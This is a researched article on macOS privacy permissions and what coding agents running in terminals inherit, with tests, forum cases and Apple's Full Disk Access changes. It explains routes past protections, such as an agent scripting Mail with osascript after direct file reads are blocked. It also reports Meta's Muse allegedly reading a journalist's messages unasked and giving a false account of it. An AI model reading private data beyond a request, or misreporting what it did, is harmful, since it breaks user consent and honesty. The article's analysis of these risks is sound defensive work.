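In April 2026, Oakley showed in The Eclectic Light Company's *Why you can't trust Privacy & Security* how intent can make the privacy settings misleading. He used macOS 26.4 and Insent, the test app from his log study. One of Insent's buttons makes the app choose a text file in Documents itself, which requires consent. Another opens a dialog where the user picks a folder, which counts as intent.

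| What the user has just done | Documents switch in settings | Can Insent choose and read a file by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the prompt for Documents | On | Yes |
| Turned off Insent's access | Off | No |
| Picked Documents in the dialog | Off | Yes |

In the last row, Insent could read files it chose itself, even though the settings still showed that it had no access to Documents. After the user picked the folder, Insent listed its contents in about four milliseconds, and neither `sandboxd` nor TCC appeared in the log extract.

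The effect was limited to the chosen folder, so picking Desktop or Downloads did not give Insent access to Documents. In Oakley's later tests, intent also overrode the settings for external volumes connected after startup, but apparently not for iCloud Drive.

To take the access back, Oakley had to reset Insent's permissions and then restart the Mac:

`tccutil reset All co.eclecticlight.Insent`

His later study suggests that Insent's access ends at each restart because macOS gives it a new UUID and no longer recognises the old one, even though the old record remains. The attribute on his Desktop folder held records for Insent from three consecutive sessions, each with a different UUID.

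A commenter on Tsai's post *Privacy & Security Settings Don’t Show Intent-Based Access* reported that the reset and restart didn't work, and that they had to start the Mac from another volume to delete the attribute. Tsai had assumed that this kind of access lasted only until the app quit. On macOS 26.4, a restart probably ends this access, but anyone who depends on that should check whether the app can still read the folder.

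Oakley first found the behaviour alarming and later described it as a feature of access by intent, not a bug. He also thought it would be hard to exploit, because the user has to pick the protected folder in a dialog. But a user who turns off an app's access to Documents would reasonably expect the app to lose that access, and there is no warning in the settings that it may not.

### Dragging a file into a terminal that is running an agent

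Many people drag a file from the Finder into a terminal to avoid typing its path. The only visible effect is that the path appears as text. In December 2019, Jeff Johnson discovered that pasting a file from the Finder into Terminal also gave Terminal access to the file. Mysk found that dragging had the same effect, and reported that any process run in Terminal could then read the file, even if it was inside another app's private container.

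Suppose the terminal has no access to Documents, and the user drags `lease.pdf` from there into an agent's prompt and asks for a summary. The agent can read the file, but if the user had typed the same path, TCC would have asked for consent or refused. The two requests look identical on screen, so the user may not understand why the first succeeds and the second fails.

Neither Johnson nor Mysk tested a coding agent, but macOS normally treats an agent's commands as the terminal's, so they should have the same access. An agent could return to the file later in the session for a different task.

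Dragging in one file exposes much less than approving a prompt for the whole Documents folder, so it is a reasonable way to show an agent a single document. Dragging in the Documents folder lets the terminal read everything in it, and turning off the terminal's Documents switch would not stop this. A rule in the agent's Seatbelt profile that denies reads of `~/Documents` should still work, because the drag changes only what the terminal may read.

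How long the access lasts is less certain. Johnson found that it survived restarts in macOS 10.15, and Mysk, who tested macOS 26.0 to 26.3.2, calls it permanent. Oakley has evidence that a restart ends it. His evidence is more specific, since he compared records from several sessions, but it comes from an ordinary app rather than Terminal, and from macOS 26.4. Mysk's list of changes in macOS 26.4 doesn't include any to what dragging a file does. Even if Oakley is right, the access could last for weeks, because many people go that long without restarting their Macs.

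### The Claude Code 2.1.132 case

In May 2026, the user in *macOS Tahoe 26.4* described how Terminal and iTerm2 lost access to a project folder in Documents. Claude Code had automatically updated to version 2.1.132 that day. After it edited files in the folder, `ls`, `cat` and `cp` failed with "Operation not permitted" in both apps, although both had Full Disk Access and permission for Documents. The Mac was running macOS 26.4.1.

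The user checked for other causes and found that Unix permissions allowed the reads, no access control list blocked them, and iCloud was not managing the folder. Identical files outside Documents were still readable. The affected folder had a 72-byte `com.apple.macl` attribute, which came back whenever the user deleted it.

The user concluded from this that macOS 26 treats the attribute as an exclusive list of allowed apps. On this theory, Claude's app was on the list and the two terminals were not, so macOS refused them despite their permissions.

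The evidence doesn't establish this. The user couldn't tell which apps the UUIDs stood for, and inferred from the attribute's 72-byte size that it named four apps, but 72 bytes is its minimum size. In Oakley's tests, a record in the attribute gave an app access that it otherwise lacked. These attributes are also very common, and if each one blocked every app it didn't name, people would constantly lose access to their own folders.

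The theory has some support, because macOS also uses `com.apple.macl` to keep other apps out of an app's private container, so the attribute can restrict access as well as grant it. Perhaps Claude Code's new version caused macOS to add a restrictive record. The headers might have shown whether macOS added one, but the user's posts give only the attribute's size. Even if it did, Full Disk Access should have let the terminals in.

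The link to the update is also uncertain. The previous version, 2.1.128, had worked, but the user said the setup had last worked about two weeks earlier. Another participant pointed out that macOS can change in the background during that time.

The user's settings included `CLAUDE_CODE_ENTRYPOINT=claude-desktop`, which suggests that Claude's desktop app, not a terminal, had started the agent. If so, TCC probably applied the desktop app's permissions to the agent, which may explain why its access differed from the terminals'.

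The user solved the immediate problem by moving the project from Documents to a folder directly inside the home folder. Another participant recommended keeping all development tools out of Documents, Desktop and Downloads. This avoids a lot of trouble, but it also lets any program the user runs read the project without consent.

The user reported the problem to Anthropic as Claude Code issue 57024. The forum thread does not include the outcome of that issue or a confirmed cause.

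The failures in *Cursor regularly loses Documents access on Mac* look similar to the Claude Code case but probably have a different cause. Commands in Cursor's terminal lost access to the whole Documents folder, and restarting Cursor restored it. The Claude Code problem affected particular folders inside Documents and occurred in two separate terminal apps.

### Protection for chosen apps' data in macOS 27

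Browsers such as Firefox and Chrome store their profiles in `~/Library/Application Support`, which TCC did not protect before macOS 27. Malware often looked there for saved passwords and login sessions.

In the macOS 27 betas, Terminal could no longer open Firefox's folder, which now had a `com.apple.macl` attribute, but it could still open MacPass's (Reguła, 2026, *Crossing the Golden Gate*). Reguła traced the difference to a set of rules inside `sandboxd`, which Apple can update through XProtect, the malware protection built into macOS.

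Apple later began distributing the rules in a file called `AppProtectionPolicy.plist`. According to The Eclectic Light Company's *What just changed in XProtect?*, the first version covers eight apps:

- the browsers Chrome, Brave, Edge and Firefox
- the chat app Discord
- the cryptocurrency wallets Ledger Live, Exodus and Wasabi

For each app, the file lists the folder to protect and the code that may open it. macOS recognises that code by its signing identifiers and its Team ID, which Apple assigns to each developer account. A few subfolders are exempt, including those where other programs register helpers for browser extensions.

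The rule for Wasabi protects `~/.walletwasabi`, a hidden folder outside Application Support. Apple could presumably protect `~/.ssh` the same way, but the first list does not include it.

Earlier versions of macOS probably ignore the file. Since macOS 13, however, XProtect has had rules that detect and report programs that open browsers' support folders, as The Eclectic Light Company explains. macOS 27 also refuses access. Because Apple delivers the rules through XProtect, it can add an app to them without updating macOS, and an agent's command could suddenly stop working.

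Users can make exceptions. BrowserFairy shows its customers how to open Files & Folders in Privacy & Security settings and turn on a separate switch for each browser. If a terminal gets the same switches, a user could let its agents read Chrome's data but not Firefox's.

### Other developers' containers

When a program tries to open another developer's container, macOS 27 blocks it instead of prompting the user. A user in *Permissions issue with Noteplan3 folder* had seen the old prompt, which said that "claude" would like to access data from other apps, every time Claude ran a task on notes in the NotePlan app.

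Apple included the change in the release notes for the first beta in June 2026, and Tsai quotes those notes in *macOS 27 Golden Gate Announced* (2026). According to *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking*, the rule depends on the Team ID, so apps from the same developer can still share data.

In *Accessing preferences in another app's sandbox*, a developer testing beta 4 describes running into the new rule with a screen saver installer, which had to change a settings file inside the container of the process that runs screen savers. The Finder showed the file, but macOS blocked the installer from reading or writing it and displayed no prompt. Terminal could not change it either, even with `sudo`. Quinn saw no reasonable way to do what the developer wanted and suggested keeping the settings in a file outside the container.

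An agent that needs data from another app's container will get the same refusal. The user may be able to export the data from the app or allow access in settings. Dragging the file into the terminal worked in Mysk's tests of macOS 26, but those tests do not cover macOS 27.

### Whether Full Disk Access overrides the new protections

Full Disk Access probably overrides both protections, but the evidence is indirect. Reguła tested a Terminal that lacked Full Disk Access, and the screen saver's developer did not say whether Terminal had it.

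MacSouverain's *macOS 27 verrouille tes données, sans le dire* (2026) argues that, for the eight apps, a program with Full Disk Access would still be blocked. The French site presents this as a deduction from how the mechanism works, not as a test result. The deduction is doubtful because Full Disk Access opened containers in macOS 26, and containers also rely on `com.apple.macl`. The article also says that Apple's release notes don't mention the protection, although Reguła had found an entry about it in July.

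Apple gives stronger evidence in its support page for macOS 27.3, where it warns that an app with Full Disk Access "can bypass system protections" and reach every file on the Mac. This should include the eight apps' folders and other developers' containers. Apple's advice to use temporary Full Disk Access as a stopgap is further evidence for containers.

However, Apple's wording is too broad to take literally. In *Detecting Full Disk Access on macOS 27*, the backup app could not open the user's TCC database even with Full Disk Access. That database may be a special case, but it shows that Full Disk Access has limits.

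| | Data of the eight apps | Other developers' containers |
|---|---|---|
| macOS 26 | Open to any program the user runs | Prompt |
| macOS 27 | Refused unless the policy or the user allows it | Refused unless the user allows it |
| With Full Disk Access in macOS 27 | Probably readable | Probably readable, with better evidence |

Someone worried about privacy should assume that an agent in a terminal with Full Disk Access can read all of this data. A backup script should not rely on that assumption, because it could miss browser profiles if the agent lacks access. Running `ls ~/Library/Application\ Support/Firefox` in the terminal, with the permission on and then off, would test the first column on a particular Mac.

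### Editing protected files by hand

The protection for browser folders also affects people who have good reasons to open them. In the comments on *Golden Gate Application Support Protection*, one Firefox user asked how they could now use a terminal or text editor in their own profile folder, which contains files meant for people to edit. They saw why the protection might help less experienced users, but thought there had to be a way to opt out. Another commenter mentioned Firefox's session backups, which users are meant to move by hand when something goes wrong.

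The complaint is understandable because the error message does not mention the setting. But according to Apple's release notes, users can manage this access in Privacy & Security, and BrowserFairy's instructions show that the switches exist for at least one app. If Terminal has a switch for Firefox, turning it on would let the user edit the profile again.

Turning the switch on would also let any agent in Terminal read the rest of the Firefox profile. Firefox stores its cookies there unencrypted, according to Mysk, and a stolen cookie can let someone into an account without the password. A user who only wants to repair a lost browser session could turn the switch on for the repair and off again before starting an agent.

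## Camera, microphone, screen and control of other apps

Full Disk Access covers files. The camera, microphone, screen and control of other apps each have separate permissions, and the user may grant a terminal some of these but not others. TCC normally checks the responsible process for these permissions too, so an agent can use any that the user has granted the terminal.

The service names below come from Apple's *Resetting access to protected resources in macOS*. It also shows which permissions have a usage description, which is the developer's explanation that appears in the permission prompt.

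| Permission | Name for `tccutil` | What it allows | Usage description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | `Camera` | Taking pictures and video | Yes |
| Microphone | `Microphone` | Recording sound | Yes |
| Screen Recording | `ScreenCapture` | Seeing what is on the screen | None listed |
| Accessibility | `Accessibility` | Operating other apps by clicking and typing | None listed |
| Input Monitoring | `ListenEvent` | Observing the keyboard and mouse | None listed |
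| Automation | `AppleEvents` | Sending commands to a particular app | Yes |

### Usage descriptions

A developer writes the usage description in the app's information file, `Info.plist`. According to Apple's *Requesting authorization to capture and save media*, an app that uses the camera or microphone needs this text and a matching entitlement. If either is missing, macOS terminates the app when it asks for access or tries to use the device.

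When a command requests access, the description of why access is needed has to be in the responsible app, as Qt Creator's developers found. A terminal's developer can't know whether a command will use the camera to scan a barcode or to film the room, so the description can only be general, and the user can't learn from it what an agent intends to do.

If the terminal has no camera description, a command that needs the camera can't work, and no prompt appears. Apple states its rule only for apps, but macOS would probably terminate the command too. The agent would then see a crash and might look for a bug in the program. The user can't fix this in System Settings, because the terminal's developer has to add the missing description.

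Qt's *multimediawidgets/camera example crashes when launched from Finder* describes a sample program for Qt 6.2 that crashed without asking for permission when opened from the Finder, but ran when started from Terminal. The sample probably had no usage description, which mattered only when it was responsible for itself. This doesn't explain why the program also ran when started with `open`, which should have made it responsible for itself.

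### Old answers and new commands

Suppose a user tried a dictation tool in the terminal last year and approved the microphone prompt. macOS keeps that approval, so an agent in the same terminal app can record sound today without asking again. The Mac still shows that the microphone is in use, but the user may not be at the desk to notice.

An app that has been refused microphone access may still be able to record if it is started from the terminal. A participant in *Ardour Does Not Ask For Mic Permissions in Catalina* described this happening in macOS 10.15 with Ardour, an audio recording program. If a user refused Ardour access and then started it from the terminal, TCC showed another prompt, this time for the terminal. If the user agreed, Ardour could record, and the terminal kept the permission. An agent that starts an app by its path could cause the same prompt.

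The Eclectic Light Company's *Managing privacy-protected devices* (2025) says that users can't remove individual apps from the camera and microphone lists. It recommends `tccutil reset Microphone`, which clears the microphone decisions for every app. As with Full Disk Access, adding `com.apple.Terminal` to the command limits the reset to Terminal. The next command run in Terminal that tries to use the microphone should cause a new prompt.

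### Screen Recording

Screen Recording lets an agent capture what other apps show on the screen. A screenshot can contain a conversation in Messages, a bank statement in a browser or a password the user has just revealed. An agent running in a terminal without Full Disk Access can't read the Messages database, but if the terminal has Screen Recording, the agent can read any conversation on display.

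Claude Code has an optional feature called computer use that lets Claude see the screen and operate apps. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI* describes it as a research preview for subscribers to its Pro and Max plans. The feature is off until the user enables it for a project, and it needs the Screen Recording and Accessibility permissions. If the permission request keeps reappearing, Anthropic tells users to check that their terminal app is listed and enabled under Screen Recording. So the user grants the permission Claude needs to the terminal app.

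Claude Code requires approval for each app Claude uses in each session, hides other apps while Claude works, and leaves the terminal's window out of screenshots. But these limits are part of Claude Code, and TCC doesn't apply them to anything else in the terminal. A test script or a different agent could capture the whole screen with Apple's `screencapture` command. A user who approves only the iPhone simulator for Claude has still let every other command in that terminal capture everything on display, even after the session ends.

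### Accessibility

Apple created the accessibility features for software that helps people with disabilities use a Mac. Such software has to work with every app, so the permission to use these features isn't limited to particular ones. With it, an agent could open Mail, read a message in the window and click Send, and potentially do anything else the user can do with a mouse and keyboard.

There is less evidence on how commands inherit Accessibility permission than on how they inherit file access. Anthropic's set-up instructions imply that a terminal's permission works for Claude Code, and Quinn's test on macOS 15.7.1 showed a child process using its parent's Input Monitoring permission. In *TCC Permission Inheritance Failure*, however, a Python program couldn't use its parent's permissions, even after the developer added an entitlement meant for inheritance and kept the parent app in the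 foreground. Users should expect an agent to have the terminal's Accessibility permission, but the permission may not work for an agent that needs it.

Agent developers treat some apps as especially risky to control. Before Claude operates a terminal or code editor, Claude Code warns that this is equivalent to shell access. It shows similar warnings for the Finder, which can read or write any file, and for System Settings. The user can approve control of all these apps, but in terminals and editors Claude may only click, not type.

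According to OpenAI's *Computer Use*, Codex in the desktop app can't automate terminal apps or itself, because this could bypass its security policies. It also can't approve privacy prompts or authenticate as an administrator. The app has its own Screen Recording and Accessibility permissions, so the user doesn't have to give either one to a terminal for Codex to see and control other apps.

The Accessibility list in System Settings can omit a program that has the permission. In *Binary executable requires Accessibility Permissions in Tahoe* (Tahoe is Apple's name for macOS 26), a developer described a command-line tool that simulates key presses. Customers with new installations of macOS 26.1 could select the tool in settings, but it never appeared in the list. On the developer's own Mac, updated from macOS 15.7, the tool was also missing from the list but kept working, even after the developer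 tried to remove the permission from every app. Quinn replied that macOS 26.1 had a serious bug affecting many privacy permissions.

### A permission for a pair of apps

Apps on a Mac can send each other Apple events, which request data or tell the receiving app to do something. *Can You Really Trust That Permission Pop-Up On macOS?* (2025) explains that people now use Apple events mostly for automation, through scripts written in AppleScript or JavaScript, and that malware has used such scripts too. An agent can run these scripts with `osascript`, a command included with macOS.

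TCC stores an Automation decision for a pair of apps, the one sending the events and the one receiving them. In System Settings, each controlling app has a separate switch for every app it has asked to control. Letting Terminal control Mail doesn't let Terminal control Calendar or let iTerm control Mail.

Once the user lets Terminal control another app, the permission applies to any script run in Terminal, for any purpose. If the user approved control of Mail for a script that files newsletters, any agent in Terminal can also control Mail. The permission covers everything that Mail lets scripts do, including both reading and sending messages.

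The controlling app needs a usage description for Automation, and many apps also need the entitlement `com.apple.security.automation.apple-events`. Without them, macOS may reject the event before the user can approve it. In May, santissimoo (2026) reported this problem with Codex's computer use inside T3 Code, a desktop app, and proposed adding both. The same agent may therefore be able to control an app when it runs in one host but not in another.

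Even apps with the right declarations can fail to get access. Tsai has often found that when he runs or tests an app from Xcode, neither the app nor Xcode prompts for Automation access, and the request fails.

### A script that reads mail

Suppose a terminal has no Full Disk Access, and a user asks an agent with no Seatbelt profile to summarise the latest mail. The agent tries to read Mail's files, and TCC blocks it. It then runs this command:

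```
osascript -e 'tell application "Mail" to get subject of messages 1 thru 5 of inbox'
```

1. `osascript` sends an Apple event to Mail.
2. TCC traces `osascript` back to the terminal and looks for a decision about the terminal controlling Mail.
3. If there is none, macOS asks the user whether the terminal may control Mail. If the user refuses, the command normally fails with error -1743, which means that it isn't authorised to send the event.
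4. If the user agrees, Mail looks up the five subject lines and returns them. `osascript` prints them, and they become part of the model's input.

When the agent controls Mail through a script, Mail opens the protected files using its own access. The terminal never touches them, so TCC doesn't check whether the terminal has Full Disk Access. The agent can therefore get data through Mail that it couldn't read with `cat`. It receives only what Mail makes available to scripts, but that includes the text of messages.

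The next time the agent runs such a script, step 3 passes without a prompt. To prevent this, the user has to turn off the terminal's switch for Mail in the Automation settings. Leaving Full Disk Access off won't prevent it.

Calendar works in much the same way. If an agent reads the calendar files directly, TCC checks the terminal's calendar permission. If it requests today's appointments through the Calendar app, TCC checks whether the terminal may control Calendar, and the app then reads its own data. A user who has denied the terminal calendar access may still have allowed it to control Calendar.

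### Reece's test with the Messages database

In *Muse privacy and trust*, Manton Reece tested in September 2026 whether Meta's Muse agent could have read a journalist's messages without permission. Reece develops the blogging service Micro.blog and added test code to its Mac app, which, like Muse, doesn't use the App Sandbox.

The code first tried to open the Messages database directly, but macOS blocked it because the app didn't have Full Disk Access. Reece then considered whether Muse might have scripted another app with that permission, and built a prototype that tried to read the database through Terminal. This triggered a second prompt, asking the user to let the app control Terminal. Reece concluded that the journalist would have noticed such a prompt, and was fairly confident that Muse doesn't read the database without permission.

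The test is good evidence for an app that has never controlled Terminal before, but weaker evidence for a Mac where the user has already allowed the app to control Terminal. In that case, TCC would use the stored decision and allow the event without a prompt. Terminal would run the command with its own Full Disk Access, and the app could receive the messages without having that permission itself. Reece didn't report testing this case, but the result follows from how TCC stores Automation decisions.

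If a code editor lacks Full Disk Access but may control a terminal that has it, an agent in the editor can reach everything the terminal can. Permission to control a terminal therefore effectively grants all the terminal's other permissions. Control of the Finder deserves similar care because the Finder has wide access to files. A user reviewing the Automation list should check what each controlled app can reach, as well as which app controls it.

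Reece's result also qualifies Jeff Johnson's 2022 warning that any app without the App Sandbox could have Terminal run a script. An app that does this through Apple events needs the user's approval the first time. Apps may be able to do it in other ways, such as having Terminal open a file, but Reece's test doesn't cover those.

Apps that use the App Sandbox also need an entitlement to send Apple events to other apps, according to Apple's *App Sandbox Temporary Exception Entitlements*.

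### Cursor's repeated prompts about Xcode

Automation decisions depend on TCC recognising the controlling app, which has been a problem for Cursor users. *Repeated macOS TCC prompt "Allow cursor-vscode to access Xcode"* describes a prompt that returned after restarts of Cursor 3.1.15, and sometimes several times in one session, as different Cursor helper processes each triggered a separate prompt.

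Besides the helpers' generic identifier, the user found a second possible cause: they lacked the Apple-events entitlement, although the main Cursor app had it.

Cursor's staff confirmed that the entitlement was missing and at first accepted the explanation. They then tested it on macOS 26.4 by having programs started by Cursor control Safari, Calendar and Keynote. Each caused a prompt, but the approval remained after a restart. The missing entitlement and generic identifier didn't cause repeated prompts in those tests, so they can't be the whole explanation.

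A second team had the problem on their organisation's managed Macs, which ran macOS 26.4.1. The prompt appeared several times in a row when multiple agents were working, even though the Automation settings showed Cursor could control Xcode. Staff again blamed the helpers and said users could only keep clicking Allow until Cursor shipped a fix.

Some of these prompts may instead come from Xcode. The usual Automation prompt uses the words "wants access to control", but this one was a request to allow "cursor-vscode" to "access Xcode". If Xcode was checking each new connection itself, that would explain why approvals for Safari, Calendar and Keynote lasted and those for Xcode didn't. Nobody in the thread tested this.

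A user who has to click Allow several times in a row will probably stop reading the prompts and may then approve control of a more sensitive app by mistake.

### Apple events in agents' sandboxes

A Seatbelt profile can block an Apple event before TCC checks it. *seatbelt sandboxer*, a guide from the security company Trail of Bits, lists sending Apple events (`appleevent-send`) as a separate operation from reading files or using the network.

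Claude Code's sandbox blocks Apple events by default, according to Anthropic. Inside it, `osascript` and `open` fail with error -600. That code distinguishes the sandbox's block from a refusal under the Automation permission, which normally produces error -1743. Changing the Automation settings won't help with error -600.

The user can lift the block with the setting `allowAppleEvents`. Claude Code ignores this setting in a project's own files, so a downloaded project can't turn it on. When the setting is on, TCC still limits which apps a command can control. But Anthropic warns that a sandboxed command can also launch other apps outside the sandbox with no prompt, where the sandbox's file and network rules don't apply. A user who only wants `open` to work can exempt that command from the sandbox instead. Claude Code then applies its normal approval rules to each use, though `open` can still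 launch any app, including one that Claude has written.

Codex also blocks Apple events by default, because nothing in the deny-by-default profile shown in *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* allows them. For a time, its developers worked on exceptions. The code change *add seatbelt permission files* introduced a `macos_automation` option, which could allow Apple events to all apps or only to those on a list, such as Notes. Similar options covered Accessibility and Calendar. Its tests checked that a profile without any of these options contained no rule for sending Apple events.

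OpenAI removed the options in March 2026, saying it no longer wanted to expose that capability. The permission profiles in OpenAI's later documentation cover only files and the network. A Codex user who wants a command to control Notes therefore has to let it run outside the sandbox, where it can send events to any app that TCC allows.

| How the command runs | Can it send Apple events? |
|---|---|
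| Claude Code, sandbox off (the default) | If TCC allows it |
| Claude Code, sandbox on | No |
| Claude Code, sandbox on with `allowAppleEvents` | If TCC allows it |
| Codex, default sandbox | No |
| Either agent, command approved to run outside the sandbox | If TCC allows it |

Seatbelt also has separate operations for the camera and microphone, `device-camera` and `device-microphone`. Because Codex's profile denies operations by default, it should stop a command from recording sound even if the user has given the terminal microphone access.

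A sandbox that blocks Apple events also prevents one way of bypassing its network rules. Otherwise, a command with no internet access could use Mail to send a message, or a browser to open an address containing private data, because the other app would make the connection. Claude Code's MCP servers run outside its sandbox, so one that controls Mail can still send messages if the user has let the terminal control Mail.

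## What a user agrees to when granting Full Disk Access

When a user turns on Full Disk Access for a terminal, they approve that app, and a coding agent that later runs in it gets the same access. The user may never have agreed to that, and TCC doesn't record why they wanted the access.

Apple begins the file access section of its platform security guide by saying it believes users should have full transparency. By that standard, it matters whether the user could have known what they were allowing.

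### Why the grant may not cover the agent

The user who granted Full Disk Access was judging the terminal rather than the agent that runs in it. A terminal comes from Apple or an established developer and doesn't need to open anyone's mail to function. The user was probably thinking of that program and the commands they expected to type.

The user may also have granted Full Disk Access before the agent existed. Someone who turned it on in 2022 to run a backup could not have weighed the risks of giving a coding agent the same access.

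Finally, macOS does not show a prompt that names the agent. When an agent in a terminal with Full Disk Access opens the Messages database for the first time, no prompt appears, so the user has no opportunity to refuse.

This makes it quite likely that the user never considered whether the permission would cover coding agents, but it doesn't settle whether they agreed to that. People can agree to things without seeing a prompt, and they can agree in advance. For example, a user who gives a backup app Full Disk Access means it to cover next year's files too.

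### Why it may cover the agent after all

A terminal exists to run whatever the user starts. It has almost no use for private files itself, so giving it Full Disk Access would be pointless if the permission didn't extend to its commands. Anyone who grants a terminal this access must therefore mean it for the commands. The user also makes a second decision by deliberately starting the agent.

Naming each program in the prompt would not help much either. The user would see `find`, `bash` or `python3`, and approving `python3` would approve every Python script on the Mac.

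This reply assumes that starting a program means agreeing to what it then does. That is nearly true of `cat ~/Documents/lease.pdf`, whose whole effect is clear from the command, but less true of a program whose behaviour depends on other people's code or on what it finds while running.

### A backup script, a package installer and an agent

| | Backup script | Package installer | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
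| Who decides what it reads | The script's author, often the user | The packages' developers | The model, based on the request and what it has read so far |
| When they decide | Before it runs | Before it runs | While it runs |
| Does its job need mail or messages? | Yes, if it copies the whole home folder | No | For some requests |
| Where the contents normally go | The backup disk | Nowhere | The model's provider |

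The grant clearly covers the backup script. The script is often the reason the user turned on Full Disk Access, so it hardly matters that macOS never listed it by name. Even a script written a year later would read the files a backup is supposed to read, in the same folders every night.

It is harder to say what a user agrees to when running a package installer. Package managers such as npm can run scripts that come with a package, and one package may bring in dozens of others by people the user has never heard of. It is more reasonable to say that the user agrees to what the installer's job requires than to everything it does. Otherwise, starting the installer would mean agreeing to let a stranger's script copy their messages, which is absurd. The problem is older than coding agents, since developers were already running strangers' installation scripts in terminals with Full Disk Access.

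An installer that opens the Messages database is plainly doing something wrong, but an agent has no fixed job, so one that opens it may be doing what the user asked. If the user asks for everything the landlord has written about the lease, that request covers reading mail, and more specifically than the earlier Full Disk Access grant did. A request to fix a failing test doesn't cover reading mail, but TCC allows it anyway.

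A user who starts an agent knowing that the terminal has Full Disk Access can reasonably be said to have agreed to the agent having it too. Many people probably don't remember that it does, because the permission never expires. They would also need to understand where the text goes. When a user runs `cat` on a message, the text appears on their own screen, but when an agent runs the same command, the text usually goes to a company's servers as well. A user who agreed to let the terminal display their messages has not necessarily agreed to send them to a company.

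If a user gave the terminal app Full Disk Access earlier, that is weak evidence that they consent to a coding agent using it, unless they knew about the grant when they started the agent or their request requires the protected data.

### The dispute over Meta's Muse

In September 2026, a dispute over Meta's Muse agent showed how hard it can be to determine later what a user agreed to. Muse is a desktop app and doesn't run in a terminal, so it normally needs its own Full Disk Access.

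Jason Aten, a columnist for *Inc.*, reported that Muse had read his private messages although he had never asked it to. According to Heer, the claim is that Muse accessed and uploaded Aten's Messages database without permission. Muse's first explanation was that it had read Aten's notifications, which Reece considers a hallucination. TechRadar, in the headline of *Meta Muse AI caught snooping through messages without permission*, accused the agent of lying about what it was doing.

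Andy Stone, Meta's vice-president of communications, said the company did not believe Muse had done this without Aten's consent. Muse needs Full Disk Access to read messages, and Stone said it also needs a feature called the Messages Connector. Aten replied that he "had explicitly declined to connect Messages" but later found it enabled in Muse's settings.

The developer Jeff Johnson, who had warned about Terminal's Full Disk Access in 2022, thought Aten had given Muse the permission and would not admit it, even to himself. In posts that Tsai quotes, Johnson published a screen recording of Muse's first launch in a virtual machine, which shows that the app can open the right page of System Settings but the user has to turn on the permission there. Johnson argued that if Muse could read the database without the permission, macOS would have a previously unknown security flaw. Tsai, more charitably,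 thinks Muse asked for the permission and Aten either forgot turning it on or didn't understand what he was doing.

Johnson's argument is strong on Full Disk Access, and Reece's test supports it. But the argument leaves out Muse's Messages Connector, which macOS doesn't control. Aten could have turned on Full Disk Access during setup, declined the connector, and still had his messages read because of a fault in Muse. He would then have a legitimate complaint even if Johnson was right about the permission.

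Nobody has established whether that happened. Heer found the dispute confusing because Aten did not clearly describe the circumstances, and Reece thought it would be very hard to reconstruct what went wrong. One fault of Full Disk Access, according to Tsai, is that users have no way to see what an app did with it.

Aten was evidently not the only person Muse had surprised, but later complaints don't show which settings he had turned on either. In November, *This seems like an extreme privacy violation* (Ma, 2026) described a report that Muse was unnerving Meta's own employees. One said Muse had sent a reminder to her personal phone to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service.

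Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta's Muse AI surprises users* warns that agents may behave unexpectedly after a user gives them access to personal data. Even if Aten did turn on Full Disk Access, he may not have expected Muse to read his messages without being asked.

A similar dispute about a terminal agent would be even harder to resolve. A Muse user can at least check whether Muse is in the Full Disk Access list. For an agent in a terminal, the list would show the terminal rather than the agent, and the user may have added the terminal long before for another reason.

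### Apple's announcement of October 2, 2026

Two days after Reece's post, Apple announced that it would change Full Disk Access. In a post to developers, it explained that the permission largely bypasses the usual privacy controls so that backup apps can work. It said some developers were using the permission in ways that exposed everything on a Mac "without users' full knowledge and understanding". Apple promised new controls that would require "very explicit user action" to grant such access. It said the change was urgent partly because the risks of this access would grow substantially as AI agents became more capable and autonomous.

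Apple did not mention Muse in these passages, but Heer thought the post was clearly a response to Aten's claim.

The announcement had no details, and many Mac users were worried. Voorhees (2026), in *Apple Announces Plan to Impose New Full Disk Access Controls*, objected that only a few of the apps he had given the permission to were backup apps. Heer worried that Apple might restrict the permission to backup apps and exempt Siri from the permission requests that competing assistants had to make. John Gruber of the Apple blog Daring Fireball feared having to authorise apps every time they did something. Ben Lovejoy of 9to5Mac urged Apple not to repeat its approach to screen recording in macOS 15, which required users to confirm their decisions every week and after every restart.

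Tsai's more fundamental criticism was that someone who installs Muse probably wants it to search some of their mail or messages, but at the time could allow this only by sharing everything. Apple seemed to be planning a scarier warning instead of a safer option, and Tsai suspected that the warning would do more to shift blame from Apple to the user than to protect anyone.

### The design in macOS 27.3 beta 2

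Apple released the new controls to developers on November 16, in the second beta of macOS 27.3. When a user adds an app to the Full Disk Access list, the default button is now Choose Folders, which lets the user give the app access to specific protected folders while macOS continues to protect the rest.

Giving the app everything takes longer. According to Tsai and Apple's support page, the user has to:

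1. click Bypass System Protections instead of Choose Folders
2. click a separate red OK button to confirm each thing the app will be able to do
3. click Turn On Full Disk Access, which is unavailable until then
4. enter a password and click Modify Settings.

Apple lists three things a user confirms when granting Full Disk Access: the app can read, change, delete and export all the user's data, access hidden and recently deleted photos, and browse websites as the user. The last may surprise people who think of Full Disk Access as a permission for documents, but the data it exposes can include browser cookies.

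The beta also changes how users let one app control others. Hackett (2026), in *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls*, quotes a 9to5Mac report that macOS 27.2 has a single switch for this, called Device Control and Data Access. An app with that access can send email, record the screen, monitor the keyboard and control any app, among other things. macOS 27.3 splits Device Control and Data Access into Accessibility, for assistive software, and System & App Protection Override, for other apps that automate tasks.

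| | Full Disk Access | System & App Protection Override |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower choice | Particular protected folders | Particular apps |
| Further option | None listed | Ask First or At Any Time, for each app |
| Confirmations needed to bypass all protections | Three | Five |

With the two extra confirmations, the user agrees to let the app control the Mac, including its apps and settings, and monitor everything the user does. A user can instead let an automation tool control Mail but not Messages. Ask First seems particularly useful for agents, because the app must ask the user before controlling Mail. With At Any Time, a decision for one task would also apply to later ones, as Automation permissions do now.

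Apple lets developers of backup apps and assistive software request an entitlement that gives new users a simpler choice between allowing and refusing access, with much the same steps as before macOS 27.3. A terminal is neither kind of app, so someone newly installing iTerm would presumably go through the longer process.

### The third beta and the release date

Apple had not released the final version of macOS 27.3 by December 6, 2026. The third developer beta came out on November 30, according to Levytam (2026), in *Apple Releases macOS 27.3 Golden Gate Beta 3 to Developers [Download]*. The next day, AppleInsider's *iOS 27.3 public beta 3 is available* (2026) reported that the final release was due later in December. Until that release, anyone using a released version of macOS has the old all-or-nothing permission.

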